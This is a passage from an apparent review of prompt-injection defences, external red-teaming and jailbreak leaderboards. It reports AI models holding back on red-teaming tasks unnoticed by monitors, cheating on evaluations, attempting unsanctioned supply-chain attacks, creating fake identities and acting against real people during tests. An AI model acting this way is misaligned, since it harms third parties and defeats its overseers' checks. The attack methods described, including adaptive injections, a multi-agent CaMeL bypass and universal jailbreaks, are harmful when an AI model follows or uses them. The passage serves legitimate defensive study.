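He and colleagues also ran the genetic search on AgentDojo to compare partial versions of RETA with the full version. The search succeeded 50% of the time against an agent trained only on static attacks, 17.5% against one trained on the attacker model's injections, and 7.5% against the full version. This is good evidence that each part helps. If the team also used these results to design RETA, the 7.5% partly reflects their choosing the version that did best on this test, although they tuned RETA's numerical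 settings on separate tasks.

RETA's effect on usefulness was mixed. On Qwen, it finished 60.8% of user tasks without an attack, close to the undefended agent's 61.9%. Under adaptive attack it finished 55.8%, the lowest of any defence on that model, while MetaSecAlign finished 69.2%. On Llama, RETA finished the most tasks. Some of its failures occurred because it rejected information the user's task required. In some successful attacks, the agent correctly described the injected instruction as untrusted but still carried it out.

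### RAISED and a claim limited to static attacks

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, wanted to avoid that kind of excessive caution. They found that agents with earlier defensive training sometimes abandoned a legitimate task halfway, for example by asking the user for a verification code that they could have looked up themselves.

RAISED starts with two copies of the same model. The first stays fixed. It invents tasks, solves them, and writes injections to insert into the material it read along the way. The second copy learns to behave, with or without an injection, as the first did without one. Its training minimises:

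L(θ) = E [ Σ D(qᵢ ‖ p(· | hᵢ)) ]

qᵢ is the fixed copy's next-token probabilities after reading clean text. The second copy, with parameters θ, produces the probabilities p after reading hᵢ, the same text with or without an injection. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The sum covers every token the model wrote while solving the task.

On Google's Gemma-4-12B, RAISED reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%. Without an attack, the agent finished 83.5% of user tasks, compared with 84.5% before the training. On a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, RAISED reduced attack success from 5.8% to 0.9%. Attack success was also 0.9% with Spotlighting, although Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack had almost always beaten a version of Spotlighting on another model. The static result on Qwen therefore cannot show whether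 RAISED is harder to break than Spotlighting.

Dhouib and colleagues make no claim about adaptive attackers. They tried one adaptive attack, PISmith, which trains an attacker by rewarding it for successful injections. In most of their combinations of model and defence, the attacker never earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They declined to report these runs as a finding because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

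PISmith was also one of the six attacks on RETA. On Llama, it succeeded in two of 40 cases against the undefended agent and in one of 40 against RETA. That difference means very little, but He and colleagues included the resulting 2.5% in RETA's average.

Dhouib and colleagues' claim is accurate because they restrict it, but a hurried reader could miss the restriction, which is in their threat model and an appendix. In the abstract, they write simply that RAISED substantially reduces the success of prompt injections. A company choosing a defence would still need someone to build an attack that works well enough to test it.

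### More rounds and more attackers

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much a test's result depends on the attacker's persistence. Their benchmark, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios. In one, the defending model decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. The attacker, also a language model, sees the defending model's response to each attempt and can try again, up to 15 times. The defending model doesn't remember earlier attempts.

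They tested three models with no added defence, using each as an attacker against all three. The table gives the percentage of contests the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 |

The overall rate was still rising when the contests ended. (In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues gave the 15-round range as 8.3% to 19.0%, which they later revised.)

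In three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the model's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who had the same 15 tries but could not see them won none of 36. This is direct evidence that adapting to the target helps, and extra attempts alone do not explain the increase.

The size of the increase partly reflects the benchmark's design. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to let attacks succeed over several rounds, which favours a low first-round success rate and a higher final one. The attacker also benefits because the defender doesn't remember earlier rounds. In a separate experiment, giving the defender that memory reduced the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. A defender without memory is realistic if an attacker sends fresh emails to an agent that handles each one separately, but less realistic for one long conversation.

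The choice of attacker made a large difference. Against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 won 2.9% of contests and another copy of Opus won 14.3%. A designer who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have missed most of the failures, even though the test was adaptive. Together, the three attackers found about twice as many distinct successful inputs against each model as the best one alone, though they had three times as many contests.

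Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful series of attacks. These worked again 67% of the time on the original model, but only 12% of the time on the other two. A collection of attacks that worked on one model can therefore make another look much safer than it is.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

RETA and RAISED depend on a model resisting injected instructions in what it reads, so testers can only estimate their strength by attacking them. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, limits what an injection can do even if it fools a model. It builds on Willison's proposal to split an agent between two language models.

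In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate the defence with a request to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. A privileged model, which sees the request but not the channel, writes a short program to read the channel, extract the address and send the message. Ordinary software runs the program, and a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the channel and returns the address.

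An injection in the channel cannot add a step to this program, because the model that wrote the program receives no input from the channel. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may still determine which branch the program follows, if the privileged model wrote those branches in advance.

The injection could also make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. A security policy checks these labels before each action and allows or blocks it. For example, a policy might forbid sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted message.

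The guarantee holds only if the user's request, the system's own instructions and the output of some tools are trustworthy, and the policies are correct. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds that information may leak through side channels, or through a series of steps that the policies permit individually. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a policy applies to one action at a time, so it cannot easily enforce a rule about a whole task, such as closing every security incident before finishing. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the complete program against such rules before running it.

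Five of CaMeL's ten authors also worked on Nasr and colleagues' retest, which left out defences like CaMeL. The team had a technical reason for this, but the decision also meant they did not test a defence some of them had designed.

### An attack on several CaMeL agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a way around the guarantee when several CaMeL agents work together. One of the five researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had also worked on CaMeL, so the test was not fully independent.

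In their example, a coordinating agent asked a second agent to fetch job applicants' information from a database, then asked a third to send a summary to a colleague. An injection in the database could not change the first two agents' programs. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, any such group of agents has this weakness if even one of its tools returns untrusted data.

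AgentDojo's standard attacks barely revealed the problem. Across five models, they succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL separately. A designer could easily have dismissed the 0.2% as noise, but all of those successes came from this weakness. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, passes untrusted data between agents separately from instructions and reduced the rate to zero.

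CaMeL's guarantee covered only a single agent, so the attack did not break it. But the attack means that a company cannot assume a group of agents has the same protection, even if each agent is secure on its own.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

On 112 industrial tasks that require several agents, CaMeL lowered the agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one further point for those two.

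Much of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for tool output it has never seen, whereas an ordinary agent can read the output before deciding what to do with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format before the agents could work reasonably well. The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version in which the planner must write every click in advance, with instructions to check the screen and branches for what the agent might find there.

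He et al. did not compare RETA with CaMeL because they considered AgentDojo unsuitable for this comparison. In some of its tasks, the agent can plan everything in advance, so an injection cannot work. In others, an agent with a fixed plan cannot get information it needs. They argue that a fair comparison requires tasks in which the agent must act on information in an untrusted document without obeying instructions hidden there.

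## Outside testers working within a scope the developer sets

Designers can reduce their influence over a test by asking other people to run it. Companies that build large language models now often invite outside experts to attack a new model before releasing it (external red-teaming). Outsiders have less reason to hope that the model passes, so they may search harder for failures. But they can broaden a test's coverage only if they can choose what to test, and the developer usually makes much of that choice.

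### What the developer decides

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises these tests. Internal teams generally decide first which risks to examine, since they know how the company developed the model and have seen the early results. Outside experts can then refine the list or add to it. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised subjects such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. Misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3.

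A risk that nobody includes in the scope may go untested, and developers tend to strengthen a model most against the risks they test. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests, where companies had concentrated their defences, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A test confined to the biological requests would make the model look about 30 times harder to jailbreak than it is for those other requests.

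The developer also decides what kind of attacker the testers should imitate. A chemist and an untrained teenager will try different things, so a test built around one may miss what the other would find. OpenAI sometimes gives testers open-ended instructions instead. When it did this with DALL-E 3, the testers found weaknesses involving misleading images, self-harm and sexual content.

OpenAI also chooses the testers, and considers their profession, education, age, gender, location and languages. If none of them is a doctor, they may miss a plausible but dangerous medical answer.

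The developer also decides which version of the model outside testers attack. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but not how well the safeguards work. A version with some or all of the safeguards may still differ from the final product, and later updates can introduce new failures. Testing the released product avoids this mismatch, but the public is already using it by then.

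Testers may work through an API or through the ordinary product. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries is easy to find with a program but very hard to find by typing each attempt by hand. A short campaign also limits how many attempts testers can make.

OpenAI usually asks testers to report findings in a set format that includes the prompt, the response, and the type and severity of harm. This format makes findings easier to turn into automated tests, but it may not suit a failure that builds up over a long conversation or across several tools. After the campaign, the company decides which of the reported responses violate its policies, and whether to write a new policy if none applies. It therefore influences both where testers look and what counts as a failure. Ahmad and colleagues accept that red-teaming also needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold developers accountable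 for the risks it reveals.

### Two OpenAI models attacked by a government institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cybersecurity safeguards of two OpenAI models in 2026. These safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate monitors that block dangerous answers. AISI found universal jailbreaks for both models, which are attacks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one.

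The table draws on the two models' system cards, the safety reports that a company publishes with a release. OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card in April and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Malicious requests that OpenAI supplied | Several rounds of attack and repair; OpenAI does not say who chose the requests |
| Special access | OpenAI does not describe any | The monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy, and live feedback from the classifiers |
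| Findings | A jailbreak that worked on every request, after six hours of expert work | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
| Repairs | Several updates, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem | Work on the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported; AISI expects further testing to find similar ones |
| Published account | OpenAI's system card | OpenAI's system card |

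The GPT-5.5 safeguards failed within the scope OpenAI had set, so a narrow scope cannot explain why the company had not already found the problem. Testers who stopped after five hours would have missed it.

OpenAI had also run an automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. With the best jailbreak from this search, an attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the figure fell to zero.

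That zero covers only a static attack, which OpenAI had used to guide its repairs. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every round, and these appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

The same caution applies to the work of four private red-teaming organisations, which attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI asked them to look for universal jailbreaks and judged the results by its own criteria. It reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch. For GPT-5.5, it similarly reports that its final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its outside campaigns. Both statements concern attacks the testers had already found and reported.

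Special access can also make a model look weaker than it would be against an ordinary criminal, who cannot read the monitor's reasoning or see the classifiers' labels. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, below an estimated cost of $14,000.

But access of this kind helps testers see which parts of a defence are effective. In a test of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also switched off certain protections so that testers could attack others separately. If several layers protect a model, one may be useless without anyone noticing, because another stops the attacks that get past it.

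### Who tells the public

When a developer writes the only public account of a test, it chooses which findings to emphasise. The problem is smaller when the tester also publishes, because readers can compare the two accounts. METR, a research group that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete, wrote its own report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI linked to the report and summarised it in its system card. METR had detected so much cheating that it did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. OpenAI suggested that the cheating might reflect better instruction-following and training that made the model more persistent.

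The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much it matters which result a developer highlights. OpenAI highlighted a test it designed itself, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra in none.

On 28 September, AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the intended victims rely on.) This result and OpenAI's can both be correct, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to exceed their instructions. But someone who knew only OpenAI's figure would have wrongly expected Astra to do better than the earlier models in AISI's test.

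OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes outside evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket. OpenAI left these findings out of the launch announcement, which far more people are likely to read.

### Public exercises

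A public agency can also set the scope. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes three exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with government partners in 2024. The exercises were a response to complaints that companies' internal red teams lack diversity and rely on the companies' own categories of harm.

The first exercise, in September and October, was part of a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in scenarios that NIST's programme had defined, trying to produce as many violations as possible. The violations were harmful advice about food from a meal planner, factual errors or absurd plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide.

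The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at a cybersecurity conference. Two teams attacked office software from four owners, looking for outputs or behaviour that fell into one of six risk categories. They also judged how useful the categories were for red-teaming. The owners had applied to take part, so any that expected embarrassing results could stay away.

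In the third exercise, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority helped test models for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that the exercise produced useful data for new benchmarks.

The paper concludes that such exercises give meaningful results and could work in many other countries. It does not include detailed rules for what counted as a valid finding or figures for how many attacks succeeded, and several of its authors worked for Humane Intelligence. The paper is good evidence that public agencies can organise these tests, but it does not establish that the public finds more failures than a company's own testers would.

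### Unstated threat models and overlooked parts of a system

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams often leave their threat models implicit. In ordinary cybersecurity, the testers and the organisation they are testing first agree on rules of engagement. These specify the scope, the type of attacker to imitate, the legal limits and when the testers may publish. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which reported a preparatory stage of this kind. (The teams may have prepared without writing about it.)

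A high success rate means little unless someone has specified what the attacker gains, because a jailbreak that extracts instructions available through a web search may count as much as one that gives a criminal real help. Sinha and colleagues therefore want red teams to define a specific threat model and keep to it. OpenAI's 2026 system cards partly do this. The GPT-5.6 card names three cyberattacks of particular concern: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar bank intrusion.

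Written rules would not necessarily make testers independent. Under Sinha and colleagues' proposal, the organisation being tested would still define the scope, with advice from the red team. The organisation would also have to let testers publish after a grace period, which could help other developers. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a method for extracting a model's training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

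A developer can also make the scope too narrow by limiting the test to the model itself. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from the work of Microsoft's internal red team. The team's experience shows which failures a test of the model alone would miss, though it cannot show what outside testers would find.

Their first lesson is to consider what a system can do and where people will use it. A model that summarises medical records can cause more harm than the same model writing stories. They also found that simple attacks often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the team wrote them on a picture.

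Another product had a flaw in an outdated video-processing component, unrelated to the language model, that could have let an attacker reach the company's internal resources. This supports Bullwinkel and colleagues' advice to look for old security problems as well as the new ones that language models introduce.

Another lesson is that red teams should look for new harms as well as the known ones that benchmarks measure. Automation lets a team try many more attacks, but people still have to judge specialised medical answers or conversations with a distressed user. Harms such as bias are common and hard to measure, and can occur when nobody is attacking the system. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI will never be complete, and that the practical aim is to make attacks more expensive.

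### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. In July 2025, the European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models in addition to running their own tests.

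The Code allows two exceptions. A company may skip the external evaluation if it can show that the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It may also do so if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

The Code requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and good information security, and requires the developer to give them adequate access, information and time. The developer may not store or analyse their test inputs and the model's answers without permission. This also protects later tests, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them. But the Code does not give evaluators sole control over which tests they run.

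The Code was still voluntary in 2026, but the legal duties behind it have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act, the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce those duties, including through fines, on 2 August 2026.

### The case for letting developers choose

Developers know their systems best and can direct testers to the parts most likely to fail. When OpenAI showed testers the monitor's reasoning, the testers no longer had to guess why an attack had been blocked.

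A developer can also direct scarce experts towards the most serious threats. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a major cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attack has 50 independent steps, each needing a separate jailbreak that works 95% of the time, and one failure ends the attack, the whole attack succeeds only 7.7% of the time. This justifies prioritizing universal jailbreaks but not ignoring the others, because an attacker may be able to retry a failed step.

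Some tests require dangerous knowledge. OpenAI has written scenarios about new biological threats and shares them only with selected outsiders. Independent testers withhold information for similar reasons. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, gives only general descriptions of the software flaws that the model discovered, because attackers might still be able to exploit them.

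Early access also gives developers time to fix problems. Before OpenAI released one of its DALL-E systems, testers found they could get around its block on sexual content with "visual synonyms", and the company strengthened the block. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that jailbreaking one for certain malicious requests took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking the other. The comparison does not show how much outside testing contributed to the difference, and AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

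Outside tests can cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber evaluations in 2026. AISI runs such tests with open internet access and with some safety filters disabled. According to OpenAI, two of the 19 events AISI identified involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another company's models.

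These are strong reasons to vet testers, protect sensitive material and sometimes delay publication, but weaker reasons to let the developer alone decide which failures to look for, because a trusted institute can choose its own tests and still keep dangerous details secret.

Expert red-teaming is also slow and expensive. Developers increasingly use AI models to do some of the work, but Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A developer that uses its own model as a tester may therefore find no failures because the model held back, and wrongly conclude that there are none.

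## Tests of frontier models designed by outside organisations

Developers usually set the scope for the testers they invite, but anyone who can buy access to a model can test it uninvited. In 2026, several outside organisations designed their own tests of frontier models, the most capable ones available, and published the results. These organisations chose the perturbations themselves, so their choices need the same scrutiny as a developer's.

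### How FAR.AI puts a price on a jailbreak

The nonprofit FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which a program can combine into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

They tried these attacks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Each area had 72 requests. To save money, they first tried every attack on eight requests per area. If an attack worked at least half the time, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked at least half the time, they tried it on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that area.

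Timm and colleagues then estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. They assumed that the attacker tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise continues to 103 attempts. (That many are needed to distinguish reliably between an attack that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time.) In simplified notation:

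cost = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (V / W) · R

Here c is the average price of an attempt, and s is the average chance that an attack passes the first eight, so the expression in square brackets is the expected number of attempts per attack. V is the number of attacks in the test, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both checks, so V/W is roughly how many attacks the attacker must try. R is 1 if the successful attacks are all different, and rises if they are variations on one idea, because ten near-copies expose only one weakness.

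### Two models held and two did not

The table shows the results for the four newest models tested. The average cost is FAR.AI's spending on the random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced. The last column gives the range of the formula's results across the areas where random attacks found a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of one | Estimated cost of the first |
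|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok and Gemini each broke for under $300, but for Gemini this is true only by the simple average. The choice of measure matters even more within a single area. Among the four areas where random attacks broke Grok, cyberattacks were the cheapest by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive by the formula, at $206. Many of the cyber jailbreaks were probably variations on one another, which lower the average cost without making the first jailbreak easier to find. The models rank in the same order on both measures.

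The red-teamer's attacks were far more effective than the random ones. On Grok, 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random attacks. A leaderboard based only on random search would have greatly understated how easily a skilled person could misuse the two weaker models.

FAR.AI describes its test conditions as identical, but some settings differed. All four models received the same attacks and requests through their developers' ordinary programming interfaces. However, Grok and Gemini used a high level of reasoning throughout, while Claude and GPT used a medium level in the first stage. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put Claude and GPT, the two models that withstood the attacks, at a disadvantage. Gemini's answers also had a much lower length limit, but fewer than 0.1% of them were possibly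 cut short.

### What "held" means

None of the 1,500 attacks was universal in any area against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attack that worked on 70% of the requests would not have counted as universal. All the attacks were also static. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because these cost more to run, though they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

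The $14,200 is a statistical limit, not an amount FAR.AI spent. The average costs imply that the random attacks cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of all possible combinations are, so Timm and colleagues set W to 3 in the formula. Up to about 300,000 of the toolkit's 100 million combinations could still be universal.

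The limit is the same for every model and area without a universal jailbreak, so we can't use it to tell whether Claude or GPT is stronger. It also stays the same whether an attacker tries every attack 103 times or drops most of them after eight. By the formula, dropping them early would cut the cost to about a thirteenth if almost nothing passed the first check. The minimum cost for an efficient attacker may therefore be well below $14,200.

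The automatic grader, an OpenAI model called GPT-5.4-mini, also affected which models counted as withstanding the attacks. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses and found that the grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed that share for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the grader missed a third of the jailbreaks, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average.

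Random attacks found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models, and the grader may have contributed to this result by missing real jailbreaks. Its standard could be met, since ten expert attacks met it on an older model, Grok 4.3. The checked responses included some from earlier Claude and GPT models, but none of those was a real jailbreak, so the grader's miss rate for these two families is unknown.

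### Other outsiders' results and the developers' replies

Testers who used other attacks also found weaknesses in well-defended models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security company 0DIN had 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Fable 5 on the day of its release. 0DIN counted 91 for Claude Opus 4.8, on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Both results can be right, because a jailbreak can work without being universal.

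FAR.AI's attacks were mostly single messages, sometimes with a fixed follow-up. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the technology company Cisco used conversations of up to five turns. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely.

Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested the four chatbots in spring 2026 and obtained a feasible plan from each in under 12 hours. An attacker may need only one such answer. The tests preceded the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they do not contradict FAR.AI's results for those models.

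Outside organisations agree more on how the models rank than on how safe the best ones are. F5 (2026), another security company, placed Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its August ranking.

Developers' figures are hard to compare with FAR.AI's because developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare each model with the one before it. The closest match is for GPT-5.6, where OpenAI's best automated jailbreak no longer worked after repairs, which agrees with FAR.AI's finding. But both results come from static attacks, and AISI's experts broke the model's safeguards by adapting their attacks.

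Comparisons with an earlier model can also mislead. Grok 4.5 resisted the ten biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but in the other four areas it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A developer that reported only the biological result would have shown a clear improvement.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that the leaderboard is not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because jailbreaks differ in severity. The objection is fair because FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and usable but not whether they were correct. Anthropic similarly writes that there is no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. But severity alone probably doesn't explain the difference between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none. Anthropic credited its models' results to its investment in safeguards.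 OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not answer a reporter's request for comment.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro with and without attacks

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but that three attacks each succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. A developer that measured only refusals of direct requests could have published a perfect safety score for this model.

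The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of a person's time. The quickest was a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model, which worked without changes. This static attack was enough to show that the safeguards were weak, but if it had failed, they could still have been vulnerable to other attacks.

The cloud company Ubicloud got very different results with another set of static attacks. It ran older public benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks and 84.4 on direct harmful requests, where FAR.AI had found no failures. The two organisations used different requests and graders as well as different attacks, but a buyer who saw only Ubicloud's scores would have thought jailbreaks were a smaller problem than direct requests.

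FAR.AI found the same pattern in another Chinese model in November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under attack.

### Gray Swan's private tests and public contests

The security company Gray Swan maintains a public record of its own safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In early December 2026, the tracker covered 78 models and 17 benchmarks, including tests of whether models help with chemical or biological weapons. The company keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

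Gray Swan takes its attacks from public contests, in which people compete for prizes by trying to break models whose names they don't know. It has held 19 since September 2024. The contests produce a wider range of attacks than a small team would probably invent. But when the company reuses an attack on a model released after the contest, the attack is static, so its failure shows little about what the same contestant could do with a few more tries.

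Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that fewer people are now able and willing to enter the contest, because attacking agents requires more technical skill than attacking chatbots. Future models could therefore seem safer partly because fewer skilled people are attacking them.

For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan reports the "chance of a break within one attempt". Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% on the chemical test and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%. These numbers look small, but an attacker can try again. For independent attempts, the formula in the first section gives these chances of at least one success:

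| Attempts | Gemini 4 Neon | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 44.4% | 13.2% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 75.6% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

After one attempt, Gemini is four times as likely as Astra to have failed. After 500 attempts, the two are almost equally likely to have failed, although an attacker would need about four times as many attempts on average to break Astra as to break Gemini.

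### Why real attempts are not independent

The 5.7% is an average over different attacks and requests, some of which will be much harder than others. If half the cases could never succeed and the other half succeeded 11.4% of the time, the average would still be 5.7%, but only about half the cases would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Any such variation lowers this share, so 99.7% is the highest it can be if each case keeps a fixed chance of success.

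That chance rises when attackers learn from their failures, as they did in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Developers can lower it by suspending suspicious accounts or repairing the weakness.

Gray Swan's contest figures also suggest that attempts are far from independent. The tracker lists 4,508 people who made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 26% of the entrants ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Many of those who never succeeded may have given up after a few tries, but skill and the reuse of working attacks probably account for much of the difference.

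A single-attempt rate is useful for comparing models under equal conditions. To judge the danger from a persistent attacker, a tester would also need to let people or programs attack the same model repeatedly and report how many cases they had broken after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

### Scenarios based on a tester's own security incident

FAR.AI and Gray Swan tested whether users could misuse a model. AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra concerned harm that an agent might do on its own initiative. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, based their scenarios on recent cases in which agents taking cybersecurity tests had attacked real open-source software projects. One case was an incident during AISI's own testing in July. (Another paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), concerns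 an Anthropic model's part in that incident.)

The team used a language model to write 100 scenarios. In each, the agent had to solve a difficult security puzzle on a specified network. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated everything outside the agent, so no real system was at risk. The team ran each scenario five times and recorded how far the agent went towards planting malicious code in an outside project.

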